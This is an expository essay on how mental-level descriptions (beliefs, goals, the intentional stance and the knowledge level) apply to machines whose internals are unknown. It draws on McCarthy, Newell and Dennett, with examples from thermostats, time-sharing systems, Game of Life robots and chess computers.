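# The intentional stance and the knowledge level: describing systems whose internals are unknown

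## What a mental-level description says and leaves out

A mental-level description covers what a system believes, knows, wants or intends, and leaves out its mechanism. People routinely use such descriptions for one another, and also for animals, companies, governments and machines. A low-level specification describes the mechanism, which may be a program, a circuit, the weights of a neural network or a physical state. Since the early 1970s, philosophers and computer scientists have tried to work out why mental-level descriptions predict anything when they omit so much, and what justifies applying them to machines.

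Suppose someone puts a lamp on the shelf below the thermostat, and from then on the living room is cold in the evenings. The fault can be explained in mechanical or mental terms, and either explanation is enough to get the lamp moved. In mechanical terms, warm air rising from the lamp heats a strip of two metals inside the thermostat, and the strip bends and opens an electrical contact, so the furnace gets no signal. In mental terms, the thermostat wrongly thinks the room is warm.

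A repairer needs the mechanical account to know which contact to clean. The mental account has a different advantage, which the Stanford computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out in *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (1979): across possible thermostats, the beliefs vary less than the devices that measure and represent the temperature. If an electronic sensor replaces the metal strip, the mechanical account no longer applies, but "it thinks the room is warm" still does.

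McCarthy described a heating fault in his own house, where separate thermostats controlled the flow of hot water upstairs and downstairs, and another ran the furnace that kept the water hot. When the upstairs got too hot, he considered two possible false beliefs. The upstairs thermostat might have believed that it was too cold upstairs, or the furnace thermostat might have believed that the water was too cold. Neither thermostat was mistaken. A controller had tried to turn off the water but couldn't, because a valve was stuck. Ascribing beliefs helped divide the possible faults into a few that one could check separately, but no list of the system's beliefs and goals would have included the stuck valve. McCarthy also saw no reason to ascribe to the system the knowledge that it couldn't stop the flow, since it had no way to report the failure or allow for it.

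### States with content

To ascribe a belief or a goal to a system is to describe the system as having that state. Such states have content, meaning they are about something. A belief is a state in which a system takes something to be so, and English usually gives its content in a that-clause, as in "the thermostat believes *that the room is warm*." Because it has content, a belief can be true or false, unlike a bent strip of metal. A desire also has content, but a desire for a warm room is unsatisfied, not mistaken, when the room is cold.

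A goal is close to a desire, except that the system also acts to bring the thing about. Allen Newell, a computer scientist at Carnegie-Mellon University and one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, treats a goal in *The Knowledge Level* (1981) as knowledge of a state of affairs that the agent strives to realise. This striving distinguishes a goal from the rest of what the agent knows. Intention is harder to define. McCarthy suggested that a machine intends an action when it believes that it will perform the action and also believes that it could do otherwise. He offered this as one axiom among others that a theory of intention might contain, not as a definition. He also mentioned the philosopher David Armstrong's further requirement of a commitment to get the thing done one way or another.

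Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean aboutness, or having content. A belief about Boston, a fear of dogs and a hope for rain all have intentionality. The word is easily confused with intending to act, which is only one case of it. Newell traces this line of thought to Franz Brentano, who in 1874 used intentionality to distinguish the mental from the physical. Brentano held that anyone who regarded a system as physical could not also ascribe intentionality to it. The main writers discussed here all dropped that consequence, which allows them to consider ascribing thoughts to a physical system such as a thermostat.

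Philosophers have commonly defined knowledge as justified true belief. Newell observes that researchers in artificial intelligence assume all knowledge contains errors but use the word anyway, so by the philosophers' definition, what they call knowledge is only belief. It makes little difference whether we say a machine "knows" or "believes" something.

The words in the that-clause are the describer's. McCarthy says a thermostat can believe the room is too cold without understanding the concept "too cold", because the internal structure of that sentence is "a part of our language, not its". A mental-level description therefore specifies what information guides the system but not the form in which the system holds it. The information might be stored in one memory cell, in the angle of a metal strip, or in no particular place. The description also omits how long the system takes to find and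 use the information.

### Three ways for the internals to be unknown

People usually reach for mental-level descriptions when they don't know how a system works inside, but "don't know" covers several situations.

A mental-level description can be used even when the mechanism is hidden. People predict what a colleague will do next without examining her neurons, and they can predict what many machines will do in the same way. McCarthy's example is a program that plans trips. It has to ascribe knowledge to travel agents and airline reservation computers, and the less it depends on how they store that knowledge, the better the program. In design work, the mechanism may not exist yet. Newell notes that programmers will say that a table "holds" some piece of knowledge before they have written, or even thought of, the process that will use the table.

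In other cases, someone knows the program but not its current state. A lift engineer standing in the lobby may have a complete listing of the control software and still not know which calls the controller has stored. "It thinks someone is waiting on the fourth floor" is a guess about that state, which the engineer can make without knowing where in memory the call is stored. McCarthy considered this situation normal for people who work with programs, since they have the listing but usually can't observe the state directly.

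Finally, a system may be fully open to inspection and still be too complex to understand. A large language model produces text using billions of numerical weights acquired in training. Anyone with the file can print every weight and record every intermediate value computed on the way to a given sentence, but they mostly can't explain why those numbers produce that sentence. Access to a system reveals a hidden mechanism, and a memory readout reveals a program's state, but neither helps much when someone already has that information and can't make sense of it.

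### The ladder of levels

People in computing routinely describe one machine in several ways, and both McCarthy and Newell start from that practice. A transistor's chemistry and the shape of its electric fields determine its properties as a circuit element. Engineers combine transistors into small circuits that act as logical elements (AND, OR, NOT), and from these they build a processor that executes a fixed set of instructions. Someone writing a compiler, which translates a programming language into those instructions, needs to know the instructions but can ignore the logical elements. A programmer using that language can ignore the instructions too.

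Newell gives the ladder a more exact form. Each level has a medium, which is the stuff that the system processes at that level:

| Level | Medium |
| --- | --- |
| Program or symbol level | Symbolic expressions |
| Register-transfer level | Bit vectors, i.e. rows of bits moving between small stores called registers |
| Logic circuit level | Single bits |
| Circuit level | Current and voltage |
| Device level | Electrons and magnetic domains |

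A level also has components that process the medium, laws for combining components, and laws that determine how the whole behaves from its parts and their arrangement. At the register-transfer level, for instance, the components are registers and functional units, transfer paths connect them, and the behaviour follows logical operations. At the symbol level, the components are memories and operations, and the machine interprets its instructions in sequence.

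Every level can be defined in two ways. The first definition uses only the level's own terms, which is why a programmer can work for years without learning electronics. The second builds each of the level's elements out of the level below. Newell insists that both definitions must exist and agree, and that neither is more fundamental.

He lists features that all these levels share. A full specification of a system at one level, with the starting and boundary conditions, determines what the system does at that level. The system's behaviour comes from its components, each acting locally on its inputs. The enormous variety of things computers do comes from structure, because a few types of component can be assembled in many ways. The medium is passive, so a bit stays the same until a component changes it.

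Newell thinks a level is more than a matter of taste about how much detail to mention, and his own illustration of this is the simplest I have found.

Anyone can describe any object by its mass, but a machine may have no description at a given level, so finding that it has one is a discovery. Most electronic circuits, for example, have no logic-level description, so no procedure can derive one from an arbitrary circuit. An amplifier has no bits to find because its voltages vary continuously.

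The levels are also approximate, because an error at a lower level can cause behaviour that nothing at the higher level explains. For example, a failing memory chip can make a correct program print a wrong sum. McCarthy's stuck valve likewise caused behaviour that a description in terms of beliefs could not explain.

Mental-level descriptions sit above the levels in the table (Newell proposed a "knowledge level" directly above the symbol level). The levels in the table describe only the inside of a machine. As Newell remarks, there is no register-transfer description of the aeroplane that carries an airborne computer, and none is needed. Beliefs and goals, by contrast, are mostly about the machine's surroundings, such as rooms, flights and people waiting on the fourth floor.

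McCarthy points out a more serious difference. A programmer can ignore the hardware completely because the values of the program's variables determine what the program will do. But when people ascribe mental structure to humans, or goals to a society, the resulting description is always highly incomplete. Higher-level observations and laws aren't enough to predict the behaviour fully, even when the underlying machinery is determinate.

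### Legitimate, useful, really there

People arguing about whether thermostats think tend to mix several questions, one of which is whether it is legitimate to ascribe a mental state to a machine. McCarthy's criterion is that the ascription should express the same information about the machine that it expresses about a person. He maintains, partly to provoke people who consider such talk sloppy, that ascribing a belief about the room to a thermostat meets this criterion. "The car doesn't want to start" seems to fail it. Said of a person, "doesn't want to" implies that she might do it if her wants changed, and nothing in the car corresponds to that. McCarthy notes that it is hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars even though they are more complex than thermostats, so complexity does not decide whether an ascription is legitimate.

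Ascribing a mental state to a machine can be legitimate without being useful. McCarthy calls an ascription useful when it helps someone understand the machine's structure or its past or future behaviour, or helps them repair or improve it. He concedes that nobody needs to ascribe beliefs to a simple thermostat, since its operation is easy to understand without them. Ascription is most straightforward for machines of known structure, he says, and most useful for things whose structure is very incompletely known. This is awkward, because it means the ascriptions that are easiest to check are the least useful. An ascription can also remain useful when the machine is broken. If somebody cuts the wires between the thermostat and the furnace, McCarthy would still like to say that the thermostat knows whether the room is too cold, because this may help whoever comes to fix it.

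A useful ascription doesn't settle whether the ascribed state is really in the system. One could hold that the thermostat's belief is only a convenient summary of what the thermostat does, or that the ascription is true only if some inner state carries the belief. Newell takes computer levels to be as real as anything else, so a claim about them can be wrong, like any scientific claim. He reads the philosopher Daniel Dennett as making them depend on the observer.

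### From 1971 to 1982

Dennett's paper "Intentional Systems", published in the *Journal of Philosophy* in February 1971, introduced what he called the intentional stance, which means predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires. McCarthy's partial draft of *Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* dates from 29 April 1976, and its section on other views about mind contains only a note that he will write it. Stanford issued the paper as a memo in March 1979, and Humanities Press published it that year in a collection edited by Martin Ringle. Newell presented the knowledge level on 19 August 1980, in the first presidential address to the American Association for Artificial Intelligence. His university published the text as a report in July 1981, and the journal *Artificial Intelligence* printed it in full in 1982.

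The three knew that their work overlapped. By 1979 McCarthy had filled in his missing section, where he called Dennett's views on the reasons for ascribing mental qualities to machines "very similar to mine". Dennett had defended the general practice, and McCarthy saw his own contribution as criteria for ascribing particular qualities to particular machines. He also thought that Dennett had credited chess programs with too much. McCarthy argued that their beliefs were almost always about particular positions and that they had almost no general beliefs about chess, which he thought explained many of their weaknesses.

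Newell wrote that he and Dennett were trying to characterise exactly the same class of systems and that rationality played the same central role in both accounts, although Dennett wrote of intentions and did not mention knowledge. He said McCarthy's paper made many of the same points as his own without embracing a new computer level. McCarthy had commented on Newell's draft, so he could have objected.

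## Reasons to ascribe beliefs even when the program is known

People who don't know how a machine works have an obvious reason to describe it in terms of beliefs. McCarthy also defended the practice in the hardest case, a program whose complete listing we have. The listing determines what the program will do in any environment, so we can predict its behavior by simulating it together with its surroundings, without mentioning beliefs.

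McCarthy argued that a description of a machine is informative only if it distinguishes the machine's present state from its past or future states, from the state it would be in under other conditions, or from the states of other machines. If ascribing beliefs helps someone make those distinctions, it is worth doing even when the program is known. He gave six reasons to think it does help. His list is short and has no examples, but he gave many elsewhere, mostly in 1983.

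### Six reasons

Like the lift engineer in the lobby, someone who has a program's full source code may not know what is in its memory at the moment. Suppose a customer deposits money in the morning and a cash machine refuses her in the afternoon. *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines* (1983), a popular article McCarthy drafted for *Psychology Today*, gives the natural explanation that the machine doesn't yet know about the deposit. The source code would not help this customer, because the relevant fact is in bank records she can't see. She can still work out which information has reached the machine.

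Simulation may also be hopeless in practice. McCarthy supposes that it might run a billion times too slowly, and it requires the environment's starting conditions and the laws by which the environment changes. Simulating an automatic travel agency, for example, would require the airlines' current records and the requests that other customers are about to make. A traveller who suspects that the program thinks he wants the lowest possible fare can predict without a computer that it will offer him an inconvenient flight.

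Ascribing beliefs and wants also lets us make general statements about a program, which no finite number of simulations can establish because each simulation covers a single run. McCarthy's *Notes on article for Psychology Today* (1983) give the example that when the program wants more paper in the printer, it beeps and displays a message. He expected someone to complain that "wants more paper" is a long-winded way of saying that the printer is out of paper, but "out of paper" would misstate when the beep comes. The program may ask early if it anticipates a big job or thinks that the only competent operator is about to leave, and it could also be wrong about how much paper is left. This reason counts only against simulation, because a programmer can sometimes prove a general statement by reasoning about the code without mentioning wants. For a short program, that may well be better.

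Beliefs and goals can be easier to understand than code. McCarthy imagined a home climate controller that knows what temperature and humidity each member of the family likes and detects who is in the room. When several people are there, it works out a compromise that takes into account who last had to put up with the wrong climate. The manufacturer may have added a formula for social rank, based on how loudly people speak. The exact rules are in a technical appendix. A child who can't read the appendix can still understand the controller well enough to say, "Tell it Grandpa's not here now."

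McCarthy expected these mental terms to help with debugging because the designers of such a controller would have used them in its specification. Someone can diagnose a false belief by reasoning in general terms about the information in the program, before reading any code. She then needs to read only enough of the code to find how the program represents that belief and what caused it.

Finally, the difference between two programs may be easiest to express as a difference in what they believe. The heating system with the stuck valve could not register its failure. McCarthy imagined a better one that would know whether its actions had succeeded, report the failures and adapt to them. With the existing system, the household adapted instead, by turning everything off until the whole house had cooled and then letting upstairs and downstairs warm up together. McCarthy observed that the system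 was physically capable of doing the same, "even if it hasn't the knowledge or the will".

### Facts that someone actually has

McCarthy called all six reasons epistemological, meaning that they come from limits on what people can find out, predict and generalise. They would matter little to someone who could read every memory cell and calculate instantly. He suggested that the same limits may explain why people describe any system at a higher level.

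*Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy and Hayes, 1969) defines three ways in which a representation of the world can be adequate. A representation is *metaphysically adequate* if the world could have that form without contradicting the facts that interest us. Examples are a collection of particles with forces between each pair and a single giant quantum wave function. A representation is *epistemologically adequate* for a person or machine if they can use it in practice to express the facts they actually have. Nobody can use particle positions to express the fact that John is at home, or his telephone number. The third kind, heuristic adequacy, which the paper mostly leaves aside, concerns whether a language can express the reasoning used to solve a problem.

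Physicists need both metaphysically and epistemologically adequate representations. They treat a gas as a huge number of moving particles when they derive its general properties, but nobody determines the position of even one molecule in a particular sample. People know the sample's pressure and temperature instead. Even a coarse description can fail to express the available information. In McCarthy's later example, a cup of hot coffee sits in front of a television camera. A list of molecules can't express what the camera picks up, and neither can the fluid physicist's much coarser account, which gives density, velocity, temperature and pressure throughout the liquid. Everyday language also can't express what people know about how to recognise a particular face.

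A computer's program listing and the full contents of its memory together form a metaphysically adequate representation of it. The customer at the cash machine can't fill in such a representation, but she can express exactly what she has found out by saying "it doesn't know about my deposit". McCarthy said his whole 1979 paper could be summarised as the claim that an epistemologically adequate representation of facts about machines needs mental concepts, especially for the intelligent machines of the future.

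Whether someone needs mental terms to describe a machine depends on who they are. McCarthy (1983), in an earlier draft of *The Little Thoughts of Thinking Machines*, conceded that the programmer who wrote an operating system might be able to translate claims about its beliefs into claims about the computer's memory. Users usually can't, even if they write systems for a living. With a good enough monitoring tool, more users could make the translation, and mental terms would be only a convenience for them.

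### The job that won't run

McCarthy's best debugging example is a time-sharing system, an operating system that let many people use one large computer as though each had their own. It divided computer time and other resources among the users and let them share files and send messages. Such a system might stay in use for years while being continually modified in small ways by people who had often not written it themselves.

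A user complains that the system will not run his program. McCarthy lists four beliefs that might explain the refusal, and remarks that testing them often takes surprisingly little understanding of the internals. He leaves out the tests, but a help desk could easily supply some:

| The system may believe that | A possible check |
| --- | --- |
| the user doesn't want to run | Submit the request again and see whether the system acknowledges it |
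| the user has just run | Wait much longer than the normal interval, then retry |
| the user's quota is exhausted | Look up the account |
| the program requires an unavailable resource | Submit a tiny program that requires almost nothing |

Some of these beliefs might be true. If the user has spent his quota, as the system believes, the system is working properly and he needs more computer time. If his account shows plenty left, the belief is false, and the maintainer can go straight to the accounting code, even if she has never read the rest of the program.

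In an earlier version of this story, in his 1983 draft, McCarthy added a different kind of possibility to the list: "Perhaps it has a bug." The other hypotheses ascribe something to the system, such as thinking that the account is out of money, but this one doesn't. It covers cases where the system has everything right about the user and his job but fails on the instruction that would start it.

The heating fault in his house was of that sort. Neither thermostat held the false belief he suspected, but those beliefs were still reasonable things to check early, since anyone can compare a thermostat's reading with the temperature of a room or a tank. With both thermostats cleared, suspicion moves to whatever lies between their signals and the hot water, which is where a plumber found the valve. McCarthy doesn't report whether the hypotheses saved the plumber any time, so his anecdote shows a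 sensible order of search and not a measured benefit. (How to measure the benefit of a mental-level description is a separate problem, which comes up later.)

A stuck valve turns up again among the explanations that someone might consider when the imaginary climate controller leaves a room uncomfortable:

- It is trying to do the right thing but can't, because the valve is stuck.
- It regards Grandpa as more important, and is keeping the room hot in case he comes in.
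- It has confused the speaker with Grandpa.
- It has forgotten what climate the speaker likes.

McCarthy attached an objection to the stuck valve example: "But then it should complain." A controller that monitors its own actions would report a stuck valve, so its silence is evidence that the valve is fine, whereas the silence of his real heating system was not. The more a machine keeps track of its own failures, the more of its physical faults someone can diagnose by asking what it believes.

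### Robots in the Game of Life

One could reply to the time-sharing example that, with better records and a faster computer, the maintainer could have simulated everything. McCarthy therefore described a world whose inhabitants have perfect records. He used the Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway. The game takes place on an unlimited grid of square cells, each on or off. At every step, an off cell turns on if exactly three of its eight neighbours are on, and an on cell stays on if two or three are. All other cells turn off or stay off.

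Conway and the programmer R. W. Gosper showed that patterns of these cells could work as general-purpose computers that reproduce themselves. McCarthy imagined several such computers, which he called Life robots, on one grid. They would be programmed to study their world, discuss it and pursue goals, sometimes together and sometimes in competition. They can know the complete physics of their world, because it is just the rule above. If the world began with finitely many cells on, they can also have a record of its initial state, stored either inside each robot or on a strip of cells they can all read.

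A Life robot can simulate the history of its world if it has empty space to grow into for extra memory. But the simulation runs slower than the world, so it never catches up with the present, let alone the future. This is clear if the robot updates a list of cells one step at a time, but less clear if it can use a mathematical shortcut to jump millions of steps ahead. Shortcuts do exist for some patterns, such as those that never change.

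McCarthy argued that no shortcut can work for every pattern. If one did, someone could build a robot that applies it to the whole grid, including the robot itself, to find out whether the robot will switch on a certain cell at a certain later time. Because the shortcut is fast, the robot would have the answer before that time and would then do the opposite. The forecast would be wrong, contradicting the assumption that the shortcut works for every pattern. McCarthy only sketched this proof, and said that the details would resemble Alan Turing's proof that no program can decide, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. *Physical unknowables* uses Turing's result directly to reach the related conclusion that no general method of forecasting exists for any deterministic system that can support a universal computer.

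*Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability* (Rummens and Cuypers, 2009) sets out the defiance argument, which depends on a system learning what has been predicted about it. Let *P* be the prediction and *A* the system's later action, each either 0 or 1. The prediction is correct if *P* = *A*. If the system learns *P* and always does the opposite, then *A* = not-*P*, so a correct prediction would require *P* = not-*P*, which is impossible. This doesn't require free will, since a trivial program can output 1 on receiving 0 and 0 on receiving 1. An observer outside the universe could still predict everything correctly, because that prediction would not be an event in the universe and could not affect what happens there.

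According to *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), arguments of this kind can't stop one agent, Alice, from predicting another, Bob, because she can seal her prediction in an envelope until he has acted. Hiding a prediction is less reliable among Life robots, since they all know the same physics and the same initial state. As Rummens and Cuypers explain, a system can defy a prediction that nobody has shown it if it can calculate the prediction for itself. A rival with enough computing power and time might do so, but a robot could still predict a simpler or slower rival without paradox.

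McCarthy then claimed, "without any idea of how to give a mathematical proof", that a successful robot will need programs that ascribe purposes and beliefs to the other robots. It would predict how they will react to its actions by assuming that they do what they believe will achieve their goals. But even if simulation is out of the question, the robot needs only some method that takes less computation, such as looking up what its rivals did in similar situations. Ascribing beliefs and goals probably has an advantage when the situation is new, but McCarthy didn't argue the point. His impossibility proof doesn't favour ascription over other methods, since ascribing beliefs won't predict every pattern either and is useful only because it doesn't have to.

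McCarthy described several ways a robot could get its psychology. The designer could build it in, or the robot could learn it from experience and pass it on through some kind of education. The robot could also work out how robots function by doing experimental biology on them, or it might derive the psychology from the physics of its world. It would need the world's initial state too, because the same physics permits infinitely many kinds of robot. He thought humans were in a similar position, because the laws of physics and chemistry allow many biologies, and the basic facts about neurons allow any mental structure. Humans are also worse off than the robots because they don't know the fundamental physics of their world and can't record its exact state.

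He thought the example of the robots suggested that much of human mental structure is not an accident of evolution, and that any successful problem solver must have something like it. This conclusion depends on the step he couldn't prove, so it is best read as a conjecture.

### Good and bad anthropomorphism

Anthropomorphism means ascribing human characteristics to things that aren't human, and McCarthy agreed with his critics that it is often a mistake. He thought it was a good idea when it lets us say something we can't say as conveniently another way. In his notes for the article, he added that it must also be informative. "The dog wants to go out" meets both conditions, because the dog doesn't always want to go out and the speaker needn't know what it will do about it. The sentence doesn't imply that the dog knows that it wants to go out, or even that it knows it is a dog.

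Shouting "This terminal hates me!" and bashing it is a bad way to ascribe mental qualities to a machine. McCarthy accepted that a machine might one day hate somebody, but it would have to be far more complicated than a terminal. The outburst also doesn't help anyone fix the problem, whereas "It thinks my quota is exhausted" gives them a reason to check the account. McCarthy considered Murphy's laws jokes, and wasn't sure whether people who ascribe personalities to cars and boats are serious.

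McCarthy treated early religion as a failed technology. People who took lightning for the hammer of Thor or Zeus tried to control it by working out what the gods knew, wanted and disliked, then placating them. When lightning struck churches, some said that God was displeased with the congregation, while others blamed an attack by evil spirits of the air. By McCarthy's account, lightning rods took a hundred years to win out over prayer. These ascriptions had content, since they told people what to do, but they failed because no spirits control the lightning. An ascription therefore has to be convenient and informative, and it also has to work when people act on it, as the four beliefs about the time-sharing system would.

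McCarthy warned his readers not to ascribe properties that a particular machine lacks, and added that people easily fool themselves when they want to believe something. Jessica Hullman (2026), in *As our daily lives involve ever more sophisticated computers, we will find*, thinks this danger is now greater than his treatment of it allows for. She reads the 1983 article as mostly defending a basic debugging technique, for settings where nobody was likely to mistake the program for something human-like in other ways. She argues that people are bad at noticing when they have slipped from reasoning "as if" to projecting, and that language models make the slip easier. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, worry that researchers' human terms for these models, though often useful, may narrow what they try to build.

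Hullman's description fits the six reasons well, since all concern someone trying to predict, understand, repair or compare machines. Her example is a suicidal person talking to a language model that writes as though it fully understands his situation and knows what is best for him. Treating the model as if it understood might help him predict its next reply, but that is no reason to follow its advice.

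## How the intentional stance produces a prediction

Attributing a belief to a system predicts its behavior only if we also assume that the system acts sensibly on what it believes. For example, a maintainer who suspects that the time-sharing system thinks a user's quota is exhausted needs this assumption to explain why it refused the user's job. Daniel Dennett built his account around the same assumption. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) sets out three strategies, or "stances", for predicting the next move of a chess-playing computer, and only one of them needs the assumption.

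### Three stances towards a chess computer

Someone who takes the *physical stance* predicts from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. In principle, she could trace the energy of her keystrokes through every circuit until the computer printed its reply. Dennett thought that the number of components she would have to track would overwhelm any human calculator. Her prediction fails if she gets the state or the laws wrong. A broken part is just one more physical fact for her to include, and this is the only stance from which anyone can predict a breakdown. In practice, people save it for faults that are easy to spot, such as a computer that is unplugged or full of flood water.

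From the *design stance*, she ignores the physical state and assumes that each part does its job. If she has the program, she can follow its instructions to work out the computer's reply to any move. She can divide the machine into routines that propose strategies and test their consequences, or more finely into multipliers and dividers, or more finely still into transistors and switches. She often needs to know very little about the design. Dennett (1981) pointed out in *True Believers* that almost anyone can tell from the outside of an alarm clock when it will ring, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The prediction fails if the clock is broken or has been filled with liquid helium.

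An opponent who takes the *intentional stance* toward a chess computer doesn't need to know its circuits or its program. She works out the best move, given the rules, the computer's goals and the information it has, and predicts that the computer will make it. This assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is good enough to find the best move, so the prediction can fail as easily with a weak program as with a broken one. Dennett said that the best chess programs of 1971 were too complex for their designers to predict from the design stance, and that an opponent's best hope was to treat the machine rather like an intelligent human player.

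One person can use all three stances, as the computer's opponent, its redesigner and its repairer. Her choice of stance is practical. Dennett thought that calling the computer's information "beliefs" or something more cautious made no difference to the predictions. But the computer must be able to use the information. Someone who owns an encyclopaedia in a language he can't read possesses its contents in a sense, but they won't guide anything he does.

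### From the situation to the move

In *True Believers*, the predictor first decides to treat the object as a rational agent. She then works out what it ought to believe, given its place in the world and its purpose, and next what it ought to want. Finally, she predicts that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs. Because she relies on what the object ought to believe and want, she can assign it beliefs and desires without looking inside it.

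For beliefs, the rule is to ascribe all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. A man in a crowded room could learn what proportion of people there wear glasses, but he normally has no interest in it, so nobody ascribes that belief to him. If he watched someone load a gun, hardly anyone would accept that he didn't know it was loaded. The rule yields slightly too many beliefs, because people forget things, and it never yields a false one. Dennett answers that a false belief needs a special history, made up mostly of true beliefs. A man may believe something false because he knows that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever, and that Jones did not mean to deceive him.

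The predictor starts by attributing desires from a short list that includes survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds desires for whatever the system believes is the best means to those ends. Very specific desires usually depend on speech. Without hearing an order, nobody could work out that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelette and half a bottle of lightly chilled white Burgundy.

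The goals needn't be human ones. Dennett imagined travellers who reach a distant planet and find creatures unlike people. If natural selection has shaped the creatures, the travellers can identify what endangers and sustains them, estimate which goals would help them survive and reproduce, and begin predicting their behaviour. A chess computer's goals are easier to find, since everyone knows what counts as winning.

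As for rationality, the predictor starts from the ideal of an agent that believes everything its beliefs imply and never contradicts itself, and lowers her estimate when it makes mistakes. She doesn't have to list infinitely many implications, only those that matter at the moment. Dennett's example is a mouse that can see a cat at one mousehole and cheese at another. Anyone would predict that it will go for the cheese. But this takes for granted that the mouse can get from "there is a cat on the left" to "I had better not go left". Without that step, the predictor can't rule out that the mouse will do something stupid, and so its beliefs tell her nothing about where it will go. (Newell's principle of rationality does the same job at the knowledge level.)

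A small chess position shows the whole procedure. The computer is playing Black, and it is Black's turn. Black has a king on g8, pawns on f7, g7 and h7, and a rook on d8. White has a king on g1, pawns on f2, g2 and h2, a rook on e1 and a knight on d5. Black's rook can take the undefended knight, but it is also guarding Black's back row. If it takes the knight, White's rook gives checkmate on e8, because the black king is trapped behind its own pawns.

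1. Assume that the computer is rational, so it will see what follows from the position.
2. Ascribe the beliefs it ought to have. It knows the rules and where every piece stands, and therefore knows that taking the knight allows checkmate.
3. Ascribe the desires it ought to have. It wants to win pieces, but it wants to avoid checkmate much more.
4. Derive the action. It will leave the knight alone for now and give its king a way out, so that it threatens to take the knight safely next turn.

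Black has sixteen legal moves here, four of which allow immediate checkmate. Seven of the sixteen carry out the plan in step 4, namely the six possible pawn moves and the king's move to f8. The procedure doesn't determine which of the seven the computer will choose. Dennett thought this was typical of chess, where a player usually has very many legal moves but perhaps only half a dozen worth considering. The stance can still rule out most legal moves when it can't identify the one that will be played.

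The prediction also depends on knowing what information the computer has. If it has a record of past games in which this opponent missed the same checkmate every time, taking the knight might be a reasonable gamble. The predictor may also be a worse player than the computer and miss the move it finds.

The procedure predicts an action, such as freeing the king, rather than a particular set of physical movements. Dennett used this point against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, who wanted laws connecting physical stimuli to bodily responses without mentioning beliefs. Suppose a mouse has learned to get food by taking exactly four steps forward and pressing a bar with its nose, and someone then moves the bar an inch further away. If its behaviour followed a law about bodily motions, the mouse should stop after four steps and jab its nose into empty air. Someone who thinks that the mouse wants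 food, and that it believes the bar will deliver it, would instead expect a fifth step.

### The lectern and the Martians

Dennett's first point in 1971 was that a thing is an intentional system only relative to the strategy someone uses to predict it. The chess computer is one for its opponent, who thinks about its goals, but not for a repairer testing its power supply. The definition doesn't depend on what the system is made of, where it came from or whether it is conscious. No one has to adopt the stance, since a player can always refuse and, in Dennett's words, "accept its checkmates".

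If a correct prediction is enough to make something an intentional system, then anything at all is one, which seems far too broad. Dennett raised this problem himself, using the lectern in the room where he was speaking. Suppose the lectern believes that it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants above all to stay there. A rational agent with that belief and that desire would stay put, and the lectern does stay put.

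Dennett answered that the stance adds no power to predict what the lectern will do. People already knew it would do nothing, and they chose its belief and desire to fit. In the chess position, the predictor fixes the computer's goals before she sees the move, so her prediction can turn out wrong. Dennett still accepted that the strategy works at least a little in some surprising cases. For example, clams stay shut while they "believe" there is danger, and people in places with late spring storms should plant apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come.

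Under this answer, much depends on what the predictor could have known in other ways, and a better-informed observer needs the stance less. An engineer can understand a thermostat without mentioning its beliefs. Dennett found it intolerable that something could be a believer for one observer and not for a cleverer one. He admitted that his earlier presentation had sometimes invited this reading, and in 1981 he discouraged it. He said that people are free to choose whether to adopt the stance, but how well it works for anyone who adopts it is an objective fact.

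The philosopher Robert Nozick suggested a hard case for this view. Imagine Martians so intelligent that people are as simple to them as thermostats are to engineers. They see Wall Street as a mass of subatomic particles and can calculate days in advance what ink marks will record the closing Dow Jones average, so they never need to ascribe beliefs to anyone. The case raises the question of whether people are believers only for observers who share human limitations.

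Dennett replied that the Martians would be missing something. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, they can predict the exact motions of his fingers and the exact vibrations of his vocal cords. But countless other motions and vibrations, his own or another broker's, would have had the same effect on the market. Martians who don't see this have failed to see "a real pattern in the world they are observing". (He later worked out what counts as a pattern in the paper "Real Patterns".)

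He then imagined a prediction contest between a Martian and a human. Both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone. She says that the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and she asks the caller to pick up a bottle of wine on the way. The human predicts that a car will stop in the drive within an hour and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian makes the same prediction, but only after calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking that prevents a collision at a junction five miles away. To a Martian without the idea of beliefs and desires, the human's success would look like magic, because the Martian could not see how anyone would know that the person who got out at the shop would get back into the car.

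Dennett noticed a flaw in the story. A Martian who bets against a human already treats the human as something with beliefs and a wish to win. He fixed this by having the human learn Martian and compete in disguise. He concluded that any being that observes, predicts and communicates must take the intentional stance at least towards itself, so the Martians must have the concept even if they fail to apply it to people. A member of his Oxford audience objected that the Martian could also use physics to predict what the disguised human would say. Dennett agreed, but thought the Martian would still be baffled that a mechanism so cut off from the relevant events had produced a true sentence about them.

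The argument shows less than Dennett's phrase suggests. Martians this powerful could also calculate what would have happened if the broker had dialled with a different finger, and enough such calculations would show them that the finger made no difference. They would only lack a short way to say what all the different orders have in common. So the stance describes a regularity that exists regardless of who is looking, and its usefulness doesn't come only from human ignorance. Whether that regularity is a belief the broker really has is a separate question that belongs to the dispute over realism.

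### When the prediction fails

Suppose the chess computer takes the knight after all. Dennett observed that when such a prediction fails, people first revise the information or goals they have ascribed to the system, and question its rationality only later. If the system is a person, they say "he must not have heard" or "he must not know English". If it is the computer, they might suspect that it has no record of the white rook on e1, or that it is set to lose to beginners.

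The predictor can test each of these guesses in the next game. If the computer again takes a piece it should leave alone, with all the pieces recorded correctly and the difficulty set to maximum, the guesses become hard to defend. She could keep ascribing odd beliefs and missed inferences to the computer, but each one makes the next prediction more cumbersome, because she can no longer count on its beliefs, goals and moves fitting together. It is simpler to ask how the program chooses its moves. It may consider only its own next move and take the most valuable piece available. This explanation moves her down to the design stance, and if it is right, she can predict the blunder every time.

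A malfunction can force her to move from the design stance to the physical stance. Suppose the program is sound and its listing shows that it will move the king, but the screen has frozen. Following the instructions won't help, because the machine is no longer carrying them out. She has to look at the hardware, where the cause might be an overheated chip or a loose cable. Dennett compared such cases to drawing the wiring diagram of an amplifier that has partly melted.

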